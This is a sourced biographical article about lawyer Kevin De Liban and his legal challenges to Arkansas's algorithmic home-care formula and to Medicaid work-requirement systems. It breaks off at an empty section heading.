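# Kevin De Liban: From Legal Aid of Arkansas to TechTonic Justice

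## Legal training and first years at Legal Aid of Arkansas

Kevin De Liban is an American lawyer who opposes harmful uses of artificial intelligence on low-income people. He spent about twelve years at Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit law firm that gives free help in civil matters to people who cannot afford a lawyer. In 2024 he founded TechTonic Justice, a national organisation that helps legal aid offices and their clients fight such systems, and he is its president. He is best known for stopping a formula that Arkansas used from 2016 to set weekly hours of home care for disabled and elderly people. He uses "AI" broadly to include simple scoring formulas like this one as well as machine learning. His background was in ordinary poverty law rather than computing or technology policy, and much of his later work against algorithms used the methods legal aid lawyers already used against any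 bad decision by a benefits agency.

He started at Legal Aid in about 2011, judging by his reference to "nine years of front-line experience" in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid Hires Director of Advocacy to Lead Fight for Equal Justice*, the November 2020 announcement of his promotion. In 2019, when the National Legal Aid & Defender Association (NLADA) gave him an award, he was managing the firm's Economic Justice group, which takes health, employment, benefits and education cases, according to NLADA's *2019 Annual Conference Awards* (2019). The Director of Advocacy post was new in 2020 and was partly paid for by a donation from the Rose Law Firm, a private firm marking its 200th anniversary. He left in 2024. By 30 September he had testified at a public hearing in New York as the founder of TechTonic Justice, before the organisation launched in November, according to citymeetings.nyc's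 *Testimony by Kevin De Liban, Founder of TechTonic Justice* (2024).

Sources differ by a year on how long De Liban worked at Legal Aid. TechTonic Justice's *Kevin De Liban* gives "more than 12 years" and the National Consumer Law Center's biography, also titled *Kevin De Liban*, gives 12, while PBS's *Arkansas Lawyer on Medicaid Work Requirements* (2025) gives 13. The difference is probably rounding, since a start in 2011 and a departure in mid-2024 would fall between the two figures. NLADA lists his 2019 award as the New Leaders in Advocacy Award. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Kevin De Liban, Director of Advocacy* lists an "Emerging Leader award", which is almost certainly the same prize, but NLADA's own name for it is safer to use.

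### Education and the way into legal aid

De Liban holds a J.D., the standard American law degree. The National Association of Community Health Centers puts the degree after his name in its speaker listing, *Kevin De Liban JD*. No reliable public source names his law school or gives the date he was admitted to the bar.

He told WREG, a Memphis television station, that he went into this line of work because he loved hip hop, whose lyrics about poverty and struggle showed him lives that a person "might not otherwise see". He had begun writing and performing rap at college on the West Coast, before moving to the Mid-South, the region around Memphis, for work. He had evidently also encountered hardship through an earlier job in an orphanage for sexually abused girls, which one of his songs draws on.

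### A lawyer in a clinic

One of his first assignments was at a health clinic in Clarendon, a small town in Monroe County in eastern Arkansas. Mid-Delta Health Systems, which runs the clinic, formed a medical-legal partnership with Legal Aid in 2010, and De Liban joined it shortly afterwards as a staff attorney, according to ABA Journal's *ABA groups are working to promote and increase medical-legal partnerships*. It was the first rural medical-legal partnership in the state, according to Friday Firm's *Arkansas Business Talks to Bill Waddell About Pro Bono Work* (2017).

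A medical-legal partnership puts lawyers and paralegals on a health care team. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Medical Legal Partnerships in Arkansas* says the aim is to "detect, address and prevent health-harming social conditions". The usual example is a child with asthma in a mouldy flat, who needs a doctor to prescribe an inhaler and a lawyer to make the landlord deal with the mould. The work extends beyond housing. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *An Introduction to Medical Legal Partnerships* (2016) lists guardianship, wills, Medicaid, Social Security, food assistance, special education and debt collection among the matters its lawyers took on for patients. The lawyers also trained medical staff to recognise a legal problem when a patient mentioned one, and held sessions for patients on their rights.

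This arrangement has two practical advantages for a lawyer who handles benefits cases. Patients who would never think of calling a lawyer will tell a nurse that their benefits have stopped, so the lawyer learns of the problem early. The doctors and therapists who can prove what a patient needs also work in the same building.

By 2019 De Liban directed two of these partnerships, one at a rural, federally qualified health center (a clinic that receives federal support to treat people in underserved areas regardless of their ability to pay) and one at a community mental health clinic. NLADA does not name either, but the first was presumably Mid-Delta.

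Part of his job in Clarendon was to recruit volunteer lawyers. Bill Waddell and Harry Light, partners at a commercial firm, were among those who took cases that Legal Aid had no capacity for. De Liban told the ABA Journal that Legal Aid needed volunteers because, for every legal aid attorney in its service area, 18,000 people were poor enough to qualify for help. (Waddell's firm, Friday Firm, lists the article under February 2020.) The figure is De Liban's own, but it fits with what the law professor Joshua Silverstein told Arkansas Business in 2017, that one Arkansan in four qualified for civil legal aid. In a state of about three million people, that is about 750,000 potential clients, who would have had around forty lawyers in total at De Liban's ratio.

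### The caseload

According to his own biography, De Liban represented more than 1,800 people at Legal Aid. Nobody seems to have published an independent count, and "represented" could cover anything from a short letter to years in court. He would have averaged about 140 people a year, so most of these matters must have been brief.

The biography lists health care, workers' rights, public benefits, special education and domestic violence. When he became Director of Advocacy, he described the Economic Justice group's work as getting people onto Medicaid, recovering wages that employers owed, and getting a decent education for children with disabilities. According to the NACHC listing, he also regularly represented people facing domestic violence while he ran that group. In February 2020, *U.S. Appeals Court Upholds Block on Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirement* (Froelich, 2020) placed him at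 the firm's West Memphis office and on the national team of lawyers in the case over rules that made people report work to keep their Medicaid.

In most of these fields, someone with little money depends on a decision by an institution, such as a state agency, an employer, or a school district. The institution has the records, and the person has a few weeks to object. Much of the lawyer's value comes from knowing the deadline and asking for the file.

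### Medicaid, home care and due process

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for low-income people. States run it under federal rules and share the cost with the federal government. Every state must cover nursing-home care for eligible people who need it, but most long-term care at home is optional for states. They usually offer it through a waiver, which is federal permission to depart from some Medicaid rules, and must show that home care will cost no more on average than care in an institution. Applicants must be disabled or frail enough to qualify for a nursing home. Arkansas's waiver programme is called ARChoices.

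The state pays mainly for hours of an aide's time. The aide helps a person out of bed, washes and dresses them, takes them to the toilet, cooks, and turns them at night if they cannot turn themselves. Losing hours is different from losing part of a cash payment because needs such as using the toilet cannot wait for a day when the aide comes. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Medicaid Work Requirements Case* quotes De Liban telling The Guardian that clients who lost hours got bed sores "because there's nobody there to turn them".

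The main constitutional protection for people in this position is due process. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court treated welfare payments as a kind of property for people who qualify for them. New York could not stop the payments first and hold the hearing later. The Court drew back somewhat in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, where it told judges to weigh three things:

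- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- what those safeguards would cost the government.

Home care scores high on the first of these, since the person may be unable to eat or move without it.

Federal Medicaid rules set out a procedure for applying the principle. The state must normally send written notice at least ten days before it cuts a benefit. The notice must include the planned action, the reasons for it, the regulation the state relies on and how to request a hearing. Someone who requests a hearing before the cut takes effect can generally keep the old level of benefit until the hearing is decided.

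Due process entitles a person to a reason for a cut and a fair chance to dispute it, but a state that provides both may still reduce the person's hours. The right to a reason matters a good deal when a formula makes the decision, because a recipient who is told only the new total has nothing to dispute. In the Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state had cut Medicaid support for adults with developmental disabilities using formulas that it kept secret. The case started at Idaho's legal aid office, as Eppink (2023), one of the lawyers involved, told the US Senate. A federal court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2016, according to the ACLU of Idaho. Arkansas introduced its own formula that same year.

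### From intake to appeal

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman has an aide for forty hours a week and learns by letter that her hours will be cut to twenty-five. When she phones Legal Aid, an intake worker asks about her income and her problem, and checks that the firm does not already represent someone on the other side. Legal Aid of Arkansas receives money from the Legal Services Corporation, through which Congress funds legal aid. The income limit for clients under that funding is 125 per cent of the federal poverty line, with some exceptions.

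The second step, and the last for many callers, is advice. A lawyer reads the letter, finds the date the cut takes effect and tells the caller to request a hearing before then, so that her forty hours continue in the meantime. The lawyer should also warn her that if she loses, the state may try to recover the cost of the extra care. Some people take the advice and go to the hearing alone.

If the firm takes the case, the lawyer asks the agency for her file and works out how it arrived at twenty-five hours. The nurse who assessed her may have recorded that she can walk to the bathroom when she cannot. The lawyer collects statements from her doctor and her aide, and a phone call to the agency may be enough to get the hours back. Otherwise, an official holds a hearing, takes evidence and lets the lawyer question the agency's witnesses. If she loses, she can ask a state court to review the decision.

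The procedure works well when the agency has misapplied its rule, but badly when the rule itself is the problem. A hearing officer can correct the nurse's answer about the bathroom, but generally has to apply the agency's rules as they stand and cannot declare one unlawful. If the assessment is correct but the result is indefensible, the lawyer has to go to court.

### One client or the rule

Deciding whether to sue is harder than it may look. An appeal can restore a client's care within weeks, but a lawsuit over the rule can take years. It also takes up lawyers' time that other callers need and puts a sick person's name and medical history into a public case.

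The lawyer also cannot put the wider cause first, because the profession's ethical rules let the client decide whether to settle. If the agency offers the woman her forty hours back on condition that she drops the suit, she may accept, and the rule stays in force for everyone else. The agency can also restore her hours without a settlement and then argue that the court has nothing left to decide. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in their position, would make this harder, but since 1996 Congress has barred programmes that receive Legal Services Corporation money from bringing one. Legal Aid of Arkansas therefore has to sue in the names of particular clients and rely on the fact that when a court strikes down a rule for them, it usually ends the rule for others too.

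But De Liban's 1,800 clients over his whole career equal only a tenth of the number of people eligible for help per lawyer in his area. About 18,000 Arkansans lost health insurance in five months under the work-reporting rules he later fought. Individual appeals could not have kept up with that, and they do nothing for people who never call. When a single rule is harming thousands of people, the case for suing over it seems very strong, provided that some clients are willing to see the lawsuit through.

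Lawyers usually learn which sort of problem they have only when the same odd letter turns up in one file after another. TechTonic Justice's *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks* describes how De Liban's colleagues investigated after desperate calls about unemployment benefits multiplied. They learned that a state identity check was flagging tens of thousands of claims as suspicious, including those of clients who had already proved who they were several times. When the state refused their request for records on how the check worked, they sued for the information.

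As Director of Advocacy from 2020, De Liban was formally responsible for designing the firm's litigation and concentrating its efforts on the issues that mattered most to its clients. He had faced the choice of where to focus in a much less orderly way as a front-line lawyer in 2016, when severely disabled people began calling Legal Aid "en masse" about cuts to their home care.

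## Stopping the home-care algorithm, 2016 to 2018

De Liban first learned of the cuts from Bradley Ledgerwood, a 34-year-old with cerebral palsy who could not use his limbs and served on the city council of Cash, a tiny town in north-east Arkansas. The state paid his parents for 56 hours of care a week. In February 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS), which runs the state's Medicaid programme, reassessed him and cut the hours to 32, though his condition had not improved. Ledgerwood had already fought DHS once over his hours, and he asked De Liban to look into the cut.

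Similar complaints followed, including one from a person who had gone into hospital after losing care. De Liban recalls that the nurses who did the assessments could not explain the results and told clients, "It's not me; it's the computer."

### How the formula set the hours

Until 2013, a DHS nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of home care to grant, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout for people on the programme. DHS then introduced a much longer questionnaire called ArPath, but nurses still decided the hours. In January 2016, DHS merged its home-care programmes for elderly people and for younger disabled adults into ARChoices, and began setting hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs).

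Under the new system, a nurse asked the 286 ArPath questions and typed in the answers. Software used the answers to about 60 of them, on matters such as fever, weight loss and ventilator use, and ignored the rest. It ran those answers through a flowchart-like series of tests and put the person in one of 23 groups. DHS had given each group a fixed number of hours, from 6 to 81 a week. Chief Justice Kemp (2017) noted in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Bradley Ledgerwood* that nurses had no power to move anyone to a different group.

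The sorting rules came from interRAI, an international nonprofit group of health researchers whose president, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, began developing such tools in the 1980s. The rules determine how much care one group gets relative to another, perhaps two or three times as much. DHS chose the number of hours for each group, so it could have kept the same groups and given them all more hours.

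The old programmes had allowed up to 48 hours of care a week for elderly people and 56 for younger ones. Under ARChoices, most people could get fewer than 40, with more only for those who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Someone like Ledgerwood, who needed help with everything but was not on a machine, was almost certain to lose hours. He lost 24 of his 56 weekly hours, or 43 per cent, which cut his care from eight hours a day to about four and a half.

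Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with dementia, was the other early client. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* put the cut to her care hours at 22 per cent. Davis (2017), in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, reported a fall from 46 hours to 35, which is 24 per cent. A fall from 45 hours to 35 would be 22 per cent, so one of the two sources is probably slightly off.

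### The arguments over the formula

Officials at the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) defended the change, saying that letting nurses set hours of care invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article that the University of Michigan republished in part. Recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of such bias. DHS also maintains that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

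DHS data up to 1 May 2016 showed cuts for 47 per cent of recipients and increases for 43 per cent. Legal Aid quoted those figures in its brief and argued that the most severely disabled people had lost the most. In TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban later put the number of people with cuts at about 4,000 out of 8,000 and left out the increases. The 4,000 may well be a projection, since DHS reassessed people once a year and its data covered only four months.

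De Liban kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". An assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which were one of the factors the algorithm counted. On a handful of questions, scoring a three instead of a four could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. He also said that catching pneumonia could move a person to a different branch of the flowchart and reduce their hours, which Fries denied. In the CXOTalk interview *AI Failure*, he said the formula ignored whether people could bathe themselves or prepare meals, although the programme pays aides to do those things.

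The algorithm's sensitivity to small differences in scores seems the most damaging of these points, because it undercuts the claim to objectivity. A nurse still had to judge whether someone scored a three or a four. De Liban said the same people got wildly different scores from one assessment to the next while their condition stayed the same. Fries said studies suggest this rarely happens. If De Liban was even partly right, nurses' judgments still strongly affected people's hours, but nurses could no longer see how.

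Fries defended the formula as a research-based way to share out limited care, and had little patience with the complaint that ordinary people could not understand it. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said. But he harshly criticized how Arkansas introduced it. He recommends that states let existing recipients keep their hours or reduce them gradually, and give staff some room to adjust the results. He said Arkansas officials ignored his advice.

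### The federal suit over letters to individuals

When Legal Aid sued in federal court on 2 May 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Jacobs, De Liban knew only that DHS was using a new computer system. He had to choose his legal claims before the details of the formula came out in the litigation.

The suit relied on due process, the federal Medicaid statute and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The easiest claim to prove was that DHS's letters did not explain the cuts, but winning on that point would only force DHS to write better letters. Legal Aid also argued that DHS had no "ascertainable standards", meaning criteria people could look up and use to check whether they had the right number of hours. Winning that argument could have threatened the formula.

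The case nearly stalled at the start. Both clients had filed administrative appeals, which put their cuts on hold, and in June the judge paused the lawsuit, apparently because neither had lost any care. Ledgerwood then won his appeal because the hearing officer found that DHS had not adequately explained the cut. With his hours safe, Ledgerwood no longer had standing to sue. To keep the case going, Jacobs's son, Louis Welch, dropped her appeal. This was a gamble, since DHS later argued that she would have won the appeal.

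On 5 July Judge D. P. Marshall (2016), in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, barred DHS from reducing Jacobs's hours until he had decided the case. But he refused to stop DHS from using ArPath or running ARChoices in the meantime.

The trial lasted three days in late October 2016. Fries came to explain the formula, and De Liban asked whether Fries could work out a person's group by hand from an assessment report. Fries did so for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that DHS had been using the wrong calculation and would restore Jacobs's hours. De Liban told the judge that this almost proved his point, since "no one in their agency caught it until we initiated federal litigation".

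The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19 per cent of recipients, though he would not call it an error, because New York used the same version. The vendor's president did admit a separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reported that the two problems lowered hours for hundreds of people, who had little chance of finding out without the lawsuit. In emails about the cerebral palsy mistake, some DHS officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. One colleague replied that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

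Marshall's judgment of 1 November 2016, a week before Jacobs died, gave her a partial win. She won her claim about notice, so DHS could not cut her hours until it sent her an adequate explanation. Marshall permanently dismissed her claim about ascertainable standards and did not decide her complaints about the hearing process.

DHS then revised its letters to list the assessment answers that had changed since the previous year, and went back to using the formula. Tammy Dobbs, another recipient with cerebral palsy, had gone from 56 hours to 32 in 2016. She got her hours back after the ruling and lost them again once DHS fixed its letters.

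In July 2017 Marshall ordered the state to pay Legal Aid $83,787.30, according to the case docket, Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. The award covered $8,007.30 in costs and $75,780 in fees for 378.9 hours of work, or $200 an hour. Legal Aid had asked for twice as much in fees. According to Davis, Marshall halved the amount because Legal Aid had lost some claims and some of its work looked unnecessary in hindsight. DHS had wanted to pay only a tenth. De Liban called the award "fair and reasonable".

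### The state suit over the missing public notice

Better letters would not restore anyone's care for long, so De Liban needed to challenge the rule itself. He used the Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a state agency to give the public at least 30 days' notice of a new rule, describe its substance or the issues involved, and take comments. A rule adopted without substantially complying with these requirements is invalid. Winning on this ground would stop DHS from using the formula on anyone in the state, but DHS could then repeat the process properly and adopt the same formula again.

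The facts strongly favoured De Liban. In August 2015 DHS had released a 242-page packet containing the proposed rule. The notice at the front covered the merger of the two programmes and a pay rise for personal care from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour, but left out RUGs. In December DHS wrote to recipients that the programme was changing its name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". Two weeks later DHS officials asked a legislative subcommittee to approve the rule, again without mentioning the new method.

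On 26 January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others sued in Pulaski County Circuit Court in Little Rock. De Liban asked the judge to at least exempt his clients from the new method and restore their old hours, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The table uses the figures from Kemp's opinion.

| Plaintiff | Condition | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
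| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | Heart failure, lung and kidney disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | Partial paralysis from a broken neck | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Leg amputation, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

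Jones testified that with 19 hours of care a week she had gone without food and sat in her own urine until her skin was irritated. Craig Cloud, the DHS official who had signed the letter to recipients, pointed out that the proposed rule and its policy manual mentioned RUGs, but admitted that the notice did not. On 7 February Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred DHS from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or reducing their hours.

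DHS appealed to the Arkansas Supreme Court. Most of the seven plaintiffs had their old hours back by the time they sued, and DHS argued that any future cut was speculative. It also argued that they should have gone through its own appeals process first. By De Liban's count, only nine of 196 people who had appealed at one stage had won, and most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural points. On 9 November 2017 the court unanimously upheld Griffen's order, agreeing that administrative appeals would be futile and that money could not make up for the harm.

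The win protected seven people. The Supreme Court had paused the rest of the case during the appeal, and everyone else on ARChoices remained under the formula until the following May.

### Workshops, videos and television

De Liban and his colleagues ran a public campaign alongside the lawsuits. They held workshops around the state to explain the formula to recipients, relatives and care providers, and in 2017 they broadcast sessions on Facebook for people who could not leave home. They also told people how to take part in government meetings and comment on proposed rules, which was useful because the case concerned the right to comment. They made videos with clients about daily life after the cuts, which De Liban says at least 30,000 people saw. An investigative television reporter in Arkansas made a three-part series.

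De Liban says press coverage forced DHS to fix errors in the formula and turned state legislators against it. The evidence for this is mostly his own account, and legislators did not oppose the formula consistently, as some voted to keep it in May 2018. The campaign probably mattered more for reaching people who would never have called a lawyer. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, cite Arkansas as an example of challenging such a formula collectively rather than one appeal at a time.

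### Getting the order obeyed

On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled that DHS had not given proper notice, and barred it from using the formula on anyone until it had "properly promulgated" a rule. DHS announced the same day that it would seek an emergency rule, which needs no public notice if the agency finds an "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Legal Aid said it would try to block one. On 17 May a panel of legislators approved the emergency rule, which contained the same formula. DHS then told Griffen in a filing that it had complied with his order.

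Griffen suspended the emergency rule on 21 May and held a hearing two days later. The official who had signed the statement justifying the rule testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent peril. Griffen called it "a manufactured emergency" and found DHS in contempt of court.

Davis (2018) reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that a security officer stepped in after the ruling when De Liban tried to confront Mark White, a DHS deputy director. De Liban said White had refused to shake his hand and sworn at him over his request that the court refer DHS's lawyers for professional discipline. White would not say whether he had sworn, but called the request unprofessional. Griffen later referred three DHS lawyers, including White, to the state's disciplinary committee. He also ordered DHS to publish figures on the people it was failing to assess.

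De Liban said DHS could go back to letting nurses set hours in the meantime. DHS said its agreement with the federal government ruled that out. On 12 June, George Failla, an official at the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, backed DHS in an email, writing that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban replied that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter, and that before 2016 Arkansas had combined ArPath with nurses' discretion.

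De Liban was right about the earlier practice, but the email is strong evidence that DHS could not return to it without risking federal money, which paid for about 70 per cent of the programme. The timing counts against DHS. It had been defending this lawsuit for more than a year, and at the contempt hearing its officials could not point to any such inquiry.

The deadlock hurt people who needed care. By 11 June DHS had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people due for their annual assessment. It had also dropped its plan for a permanent rule, blaming Griffen's remarks at the hearing, before asking him whether it could start again. It eventually held five public hearings around the state, and the new rule took effect on 1 October, about a month later than DHS had first planned. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October. By then the backlog had reached almost 2,400 applications from people waiting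 to find out whether they would get any help at home, and more than 2,800 overdue assessments, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

### How far he defeated the algorithm

The formula was back in use for less than three months. In December 2018 legislators approved a different method, based on estimates of how many minutes of help a person needs with each task, and DHS adopted it in January 2019.

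De Liban credits his side with stopping the algorithm. He writes that a court threw it out and that the legislature told the state to get rid of it, and the podcast Computer Says Maybe says he and his team managed to "eventually ban" it. These accounts are true of the five months after Griffen's order, but no court found the formula inaccurate, unfair or unlawful in itself. Marshall rejected the claim that came closest to saying so. Griffen ruled on how DHS had adopted the formula, and let DHS use it again after following the required procedure.

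The Arkansas Supreme Court weakened the result further in April 2019. It dismissed DHS's appeal against the ban as moot because the new rule was in force (Womack, 2019, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). A week later it reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that DHS had "properly promulgated" the emergency rule because it had given written reasons and legislators had accepted them. Chief Justice Kemp dissented, writing that DHS had deliberately adopted the method the court had barred (Kemp, 2019, *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*). De Liban said he respected the decision but agreed with the dissent. On the majority's reading, an agency that loses a case over public notice can bring the same rule back within days if legislators agree, and keep it in force for up to 120 days.

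DHS also had its own reasons to replace the formula. Before Griffen's May ruling, officials had already said they would switch to a new system and software provider. The new method was part of a wider plan to slow the growth of Medicaid spending by $835 million, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. It seems unlikely that DHS would have dropped the old formula as soon without the lawsuits, the exposed errors and the bad publicity. But it replaced the formula by its own choice, and the new system also used algorithms. By April 2019, Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people whom DHS had removed from ARChoices altogether under the new assessment.

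## Wider benefits cases and the turn to technology, 2018 to 2024

In June 2018, while the home-care formula was under a court ban, DHS launched a second computerised system, through which people lost their health insurance entirely. It enforced a new rule in Arkansas Works, the part of the state's Medicaid programme for low-income adults who did not qualify through a disability. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Gresham v. Azar* (2020), people aged 19 to 49 had to spend at least 80 hours a month on work, education, job training or job hunting. Healthcare Dive reported that several states planned such work requirements, but only Arkansas began removing people.

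### How a reporting website cost people coverage

People also had to report their hours every month, and could do so only on the state's website. Anyone who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. In August 2018 the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation, wrote about Cesar Ardon, a former welder who worked as a handyman after surgery for a tumour. He worked enough in July to comply, but he often could not pay his internet bill and could not get onto the website to report his hours.

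The website also shut every night at nine. In *We Saw Medicaid Work Requirements Up Close. You Don’t Want This Chaos*, a 2025 New York Times article, De Liban and Trevor Hawkins, his former colleague at Legal Aid, recalled ten-page letters that often contradicted other letters the same people received. The two had made video tutorials on using the website, but many clients still could not manage it. De Liban added on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2025) that anyone who had not logged in for 30 days had to phone the agency to get back in.

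The state had a system for identifying working people automatically, which should have spared them most of this. It missed Adrian McGonigal, who worked 30 to 40 hours a week at a poultry plant. He learned at a pharmacy counter that his Medicaid had ended. He went without medicine for his lung disease, was hospitalized several times and lost his job before Legal Aid got his insurance back. De Liban's two accounts differ slightly. He told PBS that McGonigal had reported his work, while the article describes him as unable to. Perhaps he was able to report it one month but not the next.

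By De Liban and Hawkins' count, the state removed 18,164 people in five months for not complying, and thousands more lost coverage over related paperwork. The 18,164 included people who were not working and people who were working but failed to report it, and it is unclear how many were in each group. De Liban often points out that 92 per cent of the people such rules target already work, study, care for relatives or have a disability. But that figure covers everyone the rules target, and the people who lost coverage were probably less likely to be working than those who kept it.

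### The case against the federal approval

Arkansas could impose the rule only because the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had approved it as an experiment. Federal law lets the HHS Secretary waive some Medicaid rules for a trial project that is likely to promote Medicaid's objectives. Legal Aid therefore sued HHS in Washington in August 2018, together with SPLC and the National Health Law Program, whose lawyers specialise in health care for low-income people. In June a federal judge there had cancelled the approval of a similar rule in Kentucky, in a case that both partner organisations had worked on. The legal argument therefore already existed when De Liban joined, and Legal Aid presumably contributed mainly its clients and its knowledge of how the reporting system was affecting them.

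The district court cancelled the Arkansas approval in March 2019, and the state had to stop enforcing the rule. Three appeal judges unanimously agreed on 14 February 2020. Musumeci (2020), in *3 Key Questions About the Arkansas Medicaid Work and Reporting Requirements Case*, noted that a judge appointed by President Reagan wrote the opinion. The judges found that Medicaid's main purpose is to provide medical coverage and that the Secretary had approved the project without considering its effect on coverage. They did not hold that every work requirement is unlawful.

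The government argued that work requirements would help people move to commercial insurance and improve their health, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cochran v. Gresham*. Republicans also hoped the rules would encourage work and save states money. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal but never decided it, because the Biden administration dropped the policy. On 18 April 2022 the Court set aside the earlier judgments and ordered the lower courts to dismiss the Arkansas case as moot (Supreme Court, 2022). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families complained in *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* (2022) that a 113-word order had erased several years of Medicaid law. Arkansas did not regain its work requirements, but lawyers elsewhere could no longer cite the judgments as precedent.

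De Liban told The Nation that work requirements were a failed policy idea "at least for now", a remark reproduced in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *In the News*.

### Work requirements return, 2025 to 2026

He was right to hedge, because in 2025 President Trump signed a tax and spending law that orders states to impose work requirements. The earlier rulings would have been little use against that law even if the Supreme Court had left them in place. They depended on how the Secretary had justified an experiment, and HHS needs no such justification for a requirement that Congress has written into law.

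| | Arkansas, 2018 | Federal law of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 19 to 49 | 19 to 64 |
| Requirement | 80 hours a month | 80 hours a month, or at least half-time study |
| Checks | Monthly reports by the recipient | At application and at renewal, twice a year |
| Legal basis | HHS approval of an experiment | Act of Congress |

Supporters say that people who can work should contribute something in return for benefits, and that the rule keeps Medicaid for those who really need it. They also expect it to cut $300 billion from the programme over ten years, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). De Liban replies that the savings come from taking people's coverage away. Supporters could accept that and say that the people losing it should have been working. The dispute is therefore mostly about who loses coverage, and whether the threat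 of losing it makes anyone find a job. De Liban and Hawkins write that employment did not rise in Arkansas and that the rule may even have reduced it. On television De Liban went beyond this safer claim and said that studies had linked the rule to a fall in employment.

He was also imprecise with some figures. He told PBS that Georgia's programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though his own article put it at $87 million. In the same interview he said up to 17 million people would lose insurance, a figure that covered the whole 2025 law as well as subsidies for private insurance.

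His main predictions were that hostile states would apply the law harshly, that friendlier ones could not fully protect people, and that better technology would not prevent wrongful removals. He and Hawkins also warned of 50 states running 50 different systems. They overstated the number, because the law covers only people who joined Medicaid through an expansion that 40 states adopted.

The requirement is due to start nationally on 1 January 2027. On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration told states that they could wait until 1 July before removing anyone, according to ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026). States have until 11 December to choose, and about a dozen have said they will take the extra time. Arkansas still plans to enforce the rule from January, according to News From The States' *Arkansas still set to enforce Medicaid work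 requirements Jan. 1* (2026). State officials estimate that about 42,000 people there could lose coverage, Southwest Arkansas Radio's *Arkansas Begins Medicaid Work Requirement Testing Ahead of 2027 Rollout* reported. That would be a fifth of the roughly 210,000 people enrolled in May (Hickey, *Senator Jimmy Hickey, Jr., column*, 2026). DHS says it will check wage records and other state data without using AI, but De Liban defines AI broadly enough that such an automated check would probably count.

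Nebraska started in May 2026, and its early figures partly support him. More than nine in ten people due for renewal in July and August qualified. The state denied coverage to 533 others, only 43 of them because they did not meet the requirement. Most of the rest had not sent in proof, so paperwork was again the main reason people lost coverage, as he had predicted. It is still unclear how many of those without proof were working.

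States are also diverging, as he expected. At least six will require documents from people who say they are too ill to work, according to ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026). A federal court in Boston has ruled that medically frail people should not have to meet the work requirement. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January want to reverse the requirement.

### The home-care assessment of 2019

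The system that replaced the home-care formula in January 2019 could end a person's care entirely. Nurses working for a state contractor carried out the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), and an algorithm used the answers to help determine whether the person still qualified for ARChoices. TechTonic Justice reports in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the system found 30 per cent of participants ineligible. De Liban gave a lower figure in 2022, when he said that DHS had removed more than 2,000 of the 8,000 to 9,000 people on the programme, or roughly a quarter. Both figures come from De Liban or his organisation. He also said that DHS had found the same people eligible a year earlier under the same criteria, according to a newspaper report carried by KHOZ, an Arkansas radio station.

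DHS often cut people off even though they had appealed in time to keep their care until the hearing. It wrote to Ginger Elder of Jonesboro on 15 March 2019 to say that her care would end on 25 March. DHS received her appeal by the deadline and ended her care the same day. She spent two months without an aide or delivered meals.

The cause seems to have been clerical. From March 2017 one DHS employee was responsible for checking whether appeals had arrived in time, and he received more than he could handle. From April 2018 to December 2019 nobody did the job, according to a later Legal Aid complaint reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. DHS had therefore introduced an assessment that was bound to produce many appeals while no one was responsible for acting on them.

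### Suing officials personally

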